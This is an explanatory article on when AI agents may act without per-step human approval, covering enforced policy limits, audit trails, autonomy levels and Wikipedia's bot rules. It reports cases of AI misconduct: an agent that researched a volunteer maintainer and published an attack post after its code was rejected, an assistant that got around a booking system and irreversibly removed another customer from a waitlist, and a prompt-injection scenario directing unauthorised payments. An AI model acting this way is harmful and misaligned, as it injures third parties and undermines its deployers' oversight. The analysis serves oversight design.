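# Conditional autonomy for AI agents: policy limits, audit, and when step-by-step review can be dropped

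## What conditional autonomy is

Conditional autonomy lets an AI agent act without a person approving each step, provided that it stays within limits that something other than the agent enforces and leaves a record people can check. It falls between per-step review, in which a person approves or refuses each action before it happens, and unrestricted operation, in which the agent can do whatever its tools and passwords permit. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its limits, usually wants to drop per-step review because an agent that waits for a person at every step can work no faster than that person. Dropping it can be risky because agents now move money, delete files and write to customers, and some of those actions are hard to undo.

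### How an agent acts, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through a tool, observes the outcome, and repeats. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input.

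From here on, "action" means one tool call that reads or changes something outside the model. Looking up a customer's address and deleting the customer's account are both actions. To take an action, the model writes a request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the refund tool with an account number and an amount. Nothing happens outside the model until the harness passes the request on, so the request can be checked first.

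*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run computer infrastructure, requires human approval for some tool calls. Every call passes through a gateway, which suspends those that need approval and shows a reviewer who made the request, the reason, the exact details and a preview of what would change. Each approval covers one call and then expires, so nobody can reuse it for a different action. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a comparable design for large companies, a refusal ends the operation. If nobody answers, the operation either ends or stays on hold, depending on the company's settings.

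A person can also watch a run and interrupt it. Software can help by forcing an escalation, which hands a case or an action to a person to decide. The gateway design does this with circuit breakers. For example, after repeated failed repairs to the same object, the agent stops and a person takes over the incident. In retrospective review, a person examines actions after they have taken effect and undoes what can still be undone. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries recommend control points at all three stages.

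Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can be too late to undo harm. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounted a news report about an AI assistant that got around a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. A complete log would have shown what happened, but it would not have put the other customer back on the list.

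### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. A widely used scheme for AI agents comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user and names each level after the user's remaining role.

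| Level | What the user has to do | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Plan the work, call on the agent for particular subtasks, approve anything it suggests | Full control of the workflow |
| 2: Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, and keep up frequent communication | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3: Consultant | Supply expertise and preferences while the agent plans and does most of the work | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no means of taking over |
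| 4: Approver | Resolve blockers: supply a password, deal with a failure, sign off a consequential action | Can specify beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5: Observer | Nothing, beyond watching the activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

In this scheme, autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A crude agent that runs unattended on a simple task has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action.

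Per-step review is the lowest level of this scheme. IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, adapted the scheme for its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which describes that level as one where a person reviews and approves every action. Conditional autonomy is closest to level 4, except that the deployer writes down the triggers for seeking approval in advance and software outside the agent applies them. Feng and colleagues leave open how a level 4 agent can reliably know when to seek approval. The six cyber agencies want system designers or operators to decide that rather than leave it to the agent.

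A deployer also can't tell from an autonomy level what an agent can do. IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which may run all day without supervision but could do little damage. A level 5 agent can therefore have no human supervisor and still be tightly limited, as it would be inside a sealed test environment.

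A single agent can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific computations, lets its agents read files and edit inside the user's own workflow and data directories freely, but requires approval for every write elsewhere and every job submission. In a case study that IMDA published, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, now go through with no engineer involved. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's sign-off before the agent changes anything, and the agent does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on software licences but gives no error rate, so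 the case shows that such a division is workable but not how well it works.

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, give a different reason to distrust fixed levels, which is that a system's autonomy can change while its assigned level stays the same. They cite credit-scoring tools that lenders introduced to support decisions but that came to make them in practice, because human reviewers increasingly deferred to the tools. An agent under nominal per-step review could gain autonomy in the same way. Engin and Hand also describe a threshold past which people can no longer verify every output by hand and have to rely on samples. A deployer who adopts conditional autonomy acknowledges having passed that threshold.

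### The four parts of a conditional grant

Conditional autonomy means granting an AI agent authority. That authority needs a scope, limits enforced from outside the agent, a record of the agent's actions, and a way to narrow or withdraw the authority.

The scope defines which tasks, tools and data the permission covers and how long it lasts. IMDA advises that an agent's authority should generally expire at the end of a session or after a set time, that the agent should not be able to pass it on, and that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

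Policy limits are rules about what the agent may do, enforced by something other than the agent. This is usually a policy engine, which is software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against the rules. Outside enforcement matters because an instruction to a language model influences its output but doesn't guarantee it. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), an agent told never to email customer data without approval is "statistically less likely" to do it, but it still can. IMDA likewise prefers blocking an agent's access to a tool over prompting the agent not to use it.

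The record, or audit trail, stores what the agent did, under which authority, and the results of the checks. The cyber agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, because a faulty or hijacked agent could otherwise alter the record of its own actions. Someone also has to review the record. At Dayos, a reviewer audits a cross-section of the fully automated requests every two weeks.

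Tools for withdrawing an agent's permissions are patchy. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke them later. Commercial products did better but still had gaps. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the product to revoke a session's access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but the old session still had it if the user reopened it. This fits poorly with the principle in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) that an agent's authority must remain justified by current evidence and conditions. A permission that made sense when the user granted it may no longer make sense after the agent's model or tools change.

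### Credibility-sensitive settings

A credibility-sensitive setting is work in which one wrong act can damage trust in a way that correcting the act does not repair. Most examples come from medicine, publishing, law and finance. The act need not be irreversible. A bank can reverse a mistaken payment in full and still lose the customer. If a publisher removes an invented quotation within the hour, readers will still wonder whether the other quotations are real.

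Some deployers already restrict what their agents do. In consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that organisations bear reputational risk when their agents deal with the public, and that some limit those agents to narrow, high-volume tasks such as extracting information from submitted forms or answering queries from a handbook. Bank of Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents make no decisions about the client, and designated human reviewers give final approval.

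An employee may have both the technical means and the formal authority to do something and still hold back, because it would be improper or would end their career. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that agents do not inherently have professional responsibility or respond to reputational incentives. The deployer therefore has to build in that restraint some other way or do without it.

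### An invented example: the refund agent

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An online shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools: it can read account records, issue refunds of up to $500, and email customers. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a $180 pair of boots. In three actions, the agent reads her account and finds both charges, refunds $180, and emails her to confirm. The shop receives 400 such requests a day.

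Under per-step review, an employee approves the lookup, then the refund, then the email. Over the day, that comes to 1,200 approvals, which take ten hours at thirty seconds each. A person approves every refund, but by the tenth hour those approvals may provide little protection because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone must approve many mostly harmless actions.

Under conditional autonomy, a policy engine checks each of the agent's requests in place of a human reviewer. In customer service, for example, it might let the agent look up only the account of the customer who wrote in, refund up to $500 but never more than the customer paid, and send email only to the address on file. A refund within these limits takes a few seconds and is recorded in the audit trail. A claim for $740 exceeds the limit, so it goes to an employee. A supervisor reads a sample of cases every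 week and can lower the limit to $100 or switch off the refund tool without changing the agent.

These limits still miss two kinds of problem. If the engine checks each refund separately, two $400 refunds to the same customer both pass. Catching them requires a check on the execution path, the sequence of actions the agent has taken so far on the task. The limits also allow an email that wrongly tells a customer her warranty has expired. Such an email can damage the shop's credibility, which the refund ceiling doesn't protect because it only caps the loss on a single payment.

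Without enforced limits, the agent holds full credentials for the payment system, and the $500 ceiling exists only as a sentence in its instructions. On most days, the outcome is the same as with limits. But suppose a message contains text posing as an order from head office to send $5,000 to a new card, an attack known as prompt injection. If the model complies, the payment goes through. The cyber agencies describe a related hypothetical scenario in which an attacker compromises a scheduling add-on to a support agent. The system checks the support agent's permissions only at start-up, so the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can then move on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

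### Three positions

One position is that a person should approve every consequential action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies come close to this. They want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, and they would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks regardless.

Others would let agents act within enforced limits and involve people only in the cases those limits single out. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats human approval as one step a policy can require, on the grounds that a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review. IMDA partly agrees. It calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, but still wants a person to approve payments and other irreversible actions.

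On the third view, an outside body must first grant permission. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings could void the certificate.

For the refund agent, these positions differ mainly on questions of fact. One is whether the employee clicking through 1,200 approvals catches the bad refund. Another is whether the shop can write rules that cover the misleading email as well as the oversized payment and, if it cannot, whether the agent's own confidence or a second model can catch what the rules miss. The positions also differ on whether the record shows, after a mistake, what happened and who must answer for it, and on how many refunds the agent should handle without error before the shop stops checking each one.

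## The case for human approval of every consequential action

The case for human approval begins with the claim that the more control people give an agent, the more harm it can do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defends this claim by ranking systems according to what the language model controls. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's output, which doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second level, the model picks between branches that a programmer wrote, and at the third it chooses a tool and the inputs to give it. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the top level, the only one that counts as fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code. The refund agent from the previous section is at the fourth level, because people built its three tools and the model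 only chooses which to use, when and how.

Mitchell and colleagues then assessed how 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness, fare as autonomy increases, drawing on industry surveys, case studies and news reports. Risk rises for several reasons. A model's factual mistake can lead it to choose the wrong tool, and later steps build on the result. Operations that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. Guardrails cover only what people anticipated, while an agent that writes its own code can work outside them. Some benefits also grow, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and needs less guidance, but Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy.

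They did not measure the rate of harm at any level, so their analysis can't show how steeply risk rises or whether the benefits rise faster. Their conclusion is also narrower than the view in this section. They oppose the top level and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control. They do not ask for a person to approve each action, and a multi-step agent inside enforced limits could well satisfy them. The case for human approval of every consequential action therefore needs further arguments.

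### Four reasons to ask a person first

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward protects people only if mistakes can still be corrected. A shop can sometimes recover a mistaken refund, but it can't unsend an email, and a customer wrongly told that her warranty has expired may throw her boots away before anyone catches the error. Asking first usually delays an action by minutes, whereas a wrong action can do permanent harm, so defenders of approval think the delay is justified even when errors are rare. This argument fails when the delay itself does permanent harm, as when a bank has seconds to stop a fraudulent transfer. It also doesn't justify requiring approval for an account lookup, which changes nothing.

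A person may also notice something that no rule anticipated. Suppose a customer asking for a refund on boots mentions that the account belonged to her late husband. An employee would probably pause before sending money to his old card, while the policy engine would register only a refund below $500 to the card on file. Mitchell and colleagues give a graver example from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the error was exposed only because people compared different warning systems. Those people had other instruments to consult, but an employee who sees only the amount and an approve button has less context than the agent.

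Approval also makes a named person responsible for each action. That person has a reason to take care beforehand, and anyone harmed knows whom to approach afterwards. But a deployer could accept responsibility for everything its agent does without approving any of it, so accountability supports prior approval only if signing off on a particular action makes people more careful than general liability would.

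Someone who loses a benefit, a loan or a job may also be owed a decision by a human who can listen to their side, even if software would make fewer mistakes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Under some of the exceptions, they can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. That can happen after the decision, so a person who is owed human judgment is not always owed it in advance. In the shop example, this argument matters little when the agent grants a refund, but more when it refuses one.

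These arguments carry more weight where work depends on credibility, because a correction may not restore trust. A rule about format or length can't check whether somebody said the words in a quotation. Readers, patients and courts also rely on a professional's word that someone competent has looked at the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* requires active human oversight and approval for any use of generative AI in its content, and some doctors object to automated prescribing on related grounds. A US appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over filings with more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* quotes the court's statement that no court filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified.

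### An agent that published an attack

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human behind every contribution who can show that they understand it. The agent then published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and that its post presented invented details as fact.

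The rejected task is an example of how a rule can miss context. Shambaugh had set it aside for beginners, and he had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. Nothing in the code shows that the task's purpose was to teach someone.

No one seems to have read the post before it went out. In an anonymous statement some days later, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent's operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the text. The operator had also closed off the agent's only way of consulting a human. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the post drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally and left it running.

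Nobody has verified that statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. Activity records support the first possibility, because the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the account worked day and night at regular intervals. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more guarded. It refers to "the alleged AI agent" and warns that people often misrepresent what such agents do.

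Shambaugh, the target, noticed the post himself. He spent hours that day writing a rebuttal, and the agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This is his impression rather than a survey result, but it suggests that a correction reaches a different and smaller group than the accusation, which is the problem with relying on corrections.

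Anyone who had read the draft with moderate care could have stopped it. This operator might not have, since someone who answers an agent in five to ten words might click "approve" just as quickly. The incident supports requiring human approval before an agent publishes a post about a named individual. It offers less support for requiring approval of the bug fixes, because maintainers could reject those before they took effect, as Shambaugh did.

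### People who did not check

The next two incidents differ in that a person presented the AI tools' false text to readers or a judge and had a duty to check it first.

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the matplotlib affair that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written or spoken. He noticed them and publicly asked for a correction. The article was online for an hour and 42 minutes, according to the times in the site's retraction notice, which MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) reproduces. Two days later, Ars Technica apologized in an *Editor's Note* (2026) and admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations, in breach of the site's written policy.

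The reporter, Benj Edwards, took full responsibility. According to his account in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he was working from bed with a fever and trying out an AI tool meant to extract exact quotations. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He no longer works at Ars Technica.

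Removing the story quickly did not undo all the damage. The first notice said only that the story did not meet the site's standards, and Shambaugh found that some people took this to mean that the facts of the wider story were in doubt, not the site's reporting of it. The apology drew more than 1,300 comments. Not everyone lost trust in the site, though. MediaPost's columnist called its response honourable and promised to go on quoting it "with full confidence". Shambaugh saw the episode as accountability working, because readers knew who had failed them and could demand better, whereas he could not do the same with an agent whose operator was anonymous.

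In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark suit, a lawyer's failure to check his citations harmed his client. Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable Avenue in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed and gave Feldman a chance to withdraw the brief before telling the court. Feldman's written explanation to the judge then contained a false quotation, and his next brief cited another non-existent case. He said that he had found cases through Google and put them through three rounds of AI review. The judge, Failla, concluded that he had never properly verified them.

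In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue, which lost without a ruling on its defence. In October she also awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). Affable Avenue's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

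That penalty was extreme because Feldman kept repeating the error after warnings and gave the judge evasive answers. Most lawyers receive lighter penalties. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which the judge fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course and still granted part of his motion. A law clerk had caught invented quotations in the first draft, but the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

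Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected 1,600 court documents from 35 countries that contain AI-generated errors. His database relies on public contributions and doesn't count AI-assisted filings without errors, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Charlotin notes that lawyers caught submitting such errors sometimes win on the merits but are left with their credibility "in tatters". A New York judge has warned that invented rulings may also damage the reputation of the real judges named in them.

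The newsroom and court cases strongly suggest that unchecked falsehoods do serious harm. But they are weak evidence that requiring approval prevents such falsehoods, because Edwards and Feldman were both already required to check.

### What a rare error can cost

A calculation with invented numbers shows why somebody might still pay for approval when errors are rare. Suppose a small publisher has an agent that writes and posts 10,000 summaries of medical research a year. An editor needs ten minutes to check each one, which costs $8, or $80,000 a year. One summary in 2,000 contains a serious error, so the publisher can expect five a year, each costing $200 to correct. On those figures alone, the publisher wouldn't hire the editor, because it would be spending $80,000 to avoid at most $1,000 in corrections.

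Serious errors can also damage trust. If one in five becomes widely known and drives away subscribers who would have paid $150,000 over the following years, a publisher that makes five serious errors a year can expect one such loss annually. An editor who catches 80 per cent of the serious errors changes the totals as follows.

| Expected yearly cost | No review | Every summary reviewed |
|---|---|---|
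| Editor's time | $0 | $80,000 |
| Corrections | $1,000 | $200 |
| Lost subscriptions | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $151,000 | $110,200 |

Review now saves $40,800 a year, even though 1,999 summaries in every 2,000 needed no serious correction. More generally, review pays when

r × p × (k + s × T) > c

where r is the share of serious errors that the reviewer catches, p is the chance of such an error in one summary, k is the cost of correcting it, s is the chance that it becomes widely known, T is the lasting loss if it does, and c is the cost of one review. Here the left side comes to $12.08 per summary and the right side to $8.

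The answer depends heavily on the inputs, and the publisher would have only rough estimates of some of them. If the editor catches only half of the errors, the left side falls to $7.55 and review loses money. If the agent improves until one summary in 10,000 contains a serious error, review isn't worth $8 even with a perfect editor. T is the hardest figure to estimate, because most publishers have never lost their readers' trust and have no record of what that costs. The incidents above don't settle it either, since one columnist remained confident in Ars Technica and one client lost a lawsuit.

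Averages also don't show whether a company could survive a single large loss. A large company can absorb a $150,000 loss in one year and still come out ahead over ten. A small publisher might close after one such loss, so it has reason to pay for review even if review costs slightly more than it is expected to save. But the table only compares checking every summary with checking none. Checking only the tenth that mention drug doses would cost $8,000, and if most of the damaging errors were in those summaries, the case for checking the rest would be much weaker.

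### Blame without control

The main objection to universal approval is that it can make a person responsible for an action without that person exercising any judgment. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and found a pattern in which blame could fall on a human operator who had little control over what the system did. Elish compares that operator to a car's crumple zone, except that a crumple zone protects the driver, while the operator takes the blame and so protects the technological system.

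An approval button can put someone in this position. The shop employee who has thirty seconds for each of 1,200 approvals might see a request to refund $450 to a card on file. The request results from a message with hidden instructions, which she can't see, and she approves it. She is now recorded in the log as the person who decided. Her managers and the firm that built the agent can both point to that entry without asking whether anyone in her position could have known. Having a name on the record was supposed to be a benefit of approval, but here it makes the wrong person answerable.

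The lawyers don't belong in this category. Feldman could have looked up every case he cited, and he told the court that he had access to the main legal databases. He claimed to be short of time, but he could have left out any case he couldn't verify. Of the people in that lawsuit, his client had the least control over the filings and the most to lose.

In an Illinois case from December 2025, a court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over false citations and quotations in a brief she had drafted with ChatGPT. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that other partners, including the lead lawyer, had reviewed the brief before it was filed. The lead lawyer said he did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. All the reviewers were qualified, but apparently none of them was responsible for checking whether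 the cases were real. In Kansas, three lawyers signed off AI-assisted briefs without checking them at all.

Defenders of approval can reply that these failures come from badly designed review, and that a deployer can give reviewers the time, information and authority they need. If the shop stops asking for approval of lookups, its employees have 800 refunds and emails to approve each day. At two minutes each, that takes almost 27 hours, or about four people's shifts. Reviewers also need to see the whole conversation, the account's history and a preview of what will change, preferably with a source the agent did not write, so that they can check its work. And they need to be able to refuse a request or pause the agent without missing a quota or having to justify themselves to a manager.

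The word "review" also needs a definition. Ars Technica forbids its reporters to describe material as reviewed unless they have examined it directly, according to zdw's summary in *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*. A similar rule would have exposed the gap in the Illinois case before the brief reached the court.

This reply fits Elish's position better than abandoning approval would. She calls for a new accountability framework that deals with mismatches between control and responsibility, and one way to remove a mismatch is to give the responsible person more control. If a deployer refuses to pay for that, it should take the blame for a bad approval. Researchers still need to measure how many dangerous actions well-equipped reviewers catch.

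Proper review takes a lot of time and effort, however, so someone has to choose which actions count as consequential. The shop did this when it dropped approval for lookups. Someone has to set that rule in advance, and something other than the agent has to apply it, or the agent will choose when to ask. Even the strictest version of this view therefore depends on at least one enforced rule.

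## The case for letting agents act inside enforced limits

If enforced rules can identify which actions a person must approve, they can also identify which actions an agent may take alone. Advocates of conditional autonomy would use rules this way for most of an agent's work. They think effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, argues for this view. By that standard, an employee who spends a day clicking through 1,200 harmless requests has done very little oversight.

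### Spending attention where it counts

In the refund example, an employee reviewing 1,200 actions in ten hours had thirty seconds for each. If the policy engine lets routine actions through and sends her only 60 a day, the same ten hours give her ten minutes for each, long enough to read the whole conversation and check the account's history.

Customers are safer only if enough of the dangerous actions are among those 60. Let h be the share of dangerous actions that a hurried reviewer of everything catches, u the share that an unhurried reviewer catches among those she sees, and f the share of dangerous actions that the limits send to her. Selective review catches more when

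f × u > h

In an invented example, the hurried reviewer catches 40 per cent of all dangerous actions and the unhurried one catches 90 per cent of those sent to them. The limits then have to pick out just over 44 per cent of dangerous actions for the unhurried reviewer to catch as many. If the hurried reviewer catches 80 per cent, the limits have to pick out nearly 89 per cent. These shares fall if the engine blocks some dangerous actions outright, since nobody has to catch those. The argument therefore depends on how badly people review when they have to approve every action and on how well rules separate dangerous actions from harmless ones.

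Anthropic's model Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. This suggests that few actions might need a person's review. But almost half of the sample was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does 400 times a day, so a third of its actions would count as irreversible. A shop, a clinic or a newspaper can't assume that its own share is close to 0.8 per cent.

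### Speed, consistency and the off switch

Software can also produce more actions than people can read. By 2017, programs were making about 200,000 edits a day to Wikidata, a database that supports Wikipedia, while humans made about 80,000. If approving each automated edit took thirty seconds, the job would have required more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts, and Wikidata relies on volunteers. Companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026).

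Human involvement already falls as tasks get harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but in only 67 per cent on complex ones. One explanation it offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Per-step review can also do harm by leaving a problem unfixed until someone is awake to approve the repair. Markus Nispel of Extreme Networks, a networking company, gives an example in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*. At 2 a.m., an agent traces a network problem to a faulty setting, checks that the repair falls within its limits and makes it. In the morning, a person reads a summary with links to the logs and the reasons.

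An automatic check treats the last request of the day the same way it treated the first. A deployer can also test it on old cases before relying on it. But the check applies a faulty rule just as consistently. An employee who mistypes a refund makes one mistake, whereas a refund ceiling entered as $5,000 instead of $500 applies to every customer until someone notices.

Users tend to switch off checks that interrupt them too often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Claude Code has since added an "auto mode", in which a separate model screens actions. Advocates conclude that the realistic alternative to well-placed limits is often no check at all. An employer could prevent users from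 turning on automatic approval, but that wouldn't make them read the requests they approve.

Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. They interrupt the agent in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work), compared with 5 per cent for new users. The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring. The most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five main reasons, although some cases may be counted as "corrections". Anthropic gives no accident rate for either group, so the study can't show whether experienced users were safer.

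It also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test a program before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take considerable effort and as much expertise as doing the work.

### The conditions advocates attach

Advocates want agents to work within enforced limits rather than on trust. The conditions in an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine overlap heavily with Nispel's. Both include the four parts of a conditional grant: a narrow scope, limits enforced through the agent's permissions, an audit trail and a way to withdraw access. Nispel wants the audit trail to include what the agent was allowed to do and why.

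Infosecurity Magazine's article adds that each agent should have a named owner who reviews its behaviour, responds when something goes wrong and has the authority to restrict or suspend it. People should also be able to reverse the agent's actions wherever that is technically possible. If they might not be able to reverse an action, the deployer should require stricter approval, simulate it first or carry it out in stages.

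Both articles recommend extending autonomy gradually. Nispel would start an agent in "suggestion mode", in which it only proposes actions. Infosecurity Magazine's article calls for a new assessment whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change materially. It also recommends keeping human approval for high-impact actions, provided the reviewer has enough context and a realistic chance to say no.

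Some of these advocates have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells agents and earns more when they do more work. Extreme Networks sells products for managing networks, and the agent that goes wrong in Nispel's article is home-made and makes three other changes that nobody flags. Their arguments may still be right, but a deployer should want evidence from people with less at stake.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the non-profit research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi and Singh agree that putting a human in the loop isn't enough. They argue that people also need to shape an agent's task and permissions beforehand, watch for serious failures during the work and reconstruct events afterwards, though each of these practices has limits. They point out that agents act so fast that a small mistake can spread through several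 systems, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the audit.

### Wikipedia's bots

Although Wikipedia depends on readers' trust, it has let bots edit without step-by-step review since 2002. Most are simple programs that do repetitive jobs such as fixing formatting or removing vandalism.

English Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot's operator to file a public request that states precisely what the bot will do, and to show that the task is harmless, useful and wanted by other editors. Anyone may comment on the request. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers, then usually authorises a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves that task only, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving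 licence, because even a good driver commits an offence by driving without one, and holding one does not excuse speeding.

After approval, nobody checks each edit in advance. The bot works from its own account, usually with "Bot" in the name. Every edit is recorded in the page's public history, and any editor can restore the previous version. People may look at bot edits less than human ones, because the site's list of recent changes hides them by default. Bots on non-urgent tasks are supposed to work slowly so that people have time to review their edits, and the accepted norm is at most twenty edits a minute unless a faster rate is explicitly approved.

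Many bots have a stop button on their user page. If a bot has none or the matter is urgent, an administrator can block the account. The community can also re-examine a bot's approval and revoke it. The operator remains responsible for repairing any damage.

The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because a program can easily "correct" a misspelling that belongs in a quotation. Editors can make an exception if they agree to tolerate a certain rate of such errors, or if the operator shows that none will occur.

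### Choosing ClueBot NG's error rate

ClueBot NG, a bot that has reverted vandalism since 2010, works under such an exception. Its neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, scores each new edit by how closely it resembles vandalism, and the bot reverts edits that score above a threshold. The maintainers choose a false-positive rate, the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly revert. They then run the network on edits that people have labelled and set the threshold so that only that share of the good edits scores above it. The chosen rate determines how much vandalism the bot catches.

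In the trial discussion, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), editors posted examples of good-faith edits that the bot had reverted. One of the bot's developers replied that false positives were essentially inevitable, and that people generally accepted the rate at that time, 0.25 per cent, in exchange for removing over half of all vandalism. The maintainers later settled on a rate of 0.1 per cent, at which they estimated that the bot caught about 40 per cent of vandalism.

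Suppose, to use round numbers, that Wikipedia receives 100,000 edits in a day and 5,000 are vandalism.

| False-positive rate | Vandalism removed | Vandalism left for people | Good edits wrongly reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 238 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 95 |

The stricter setting avoids wrongly reverting 143 good edits but leaves volunteers another 500 bad ones to find, about 3.5 for each good edit spared. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrongful revert does, for example by driving away a newcomer, and calculation can't settle that.

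At either setting, the bot misses at least about half of the vandalism in this example. It is still useful because human patrollers review edits after it does. A policy engine that let through half of all fraudulent refunds would be much less useful unless the shop also had people reviewing refunds afterward.

### Language models on Wikipedia

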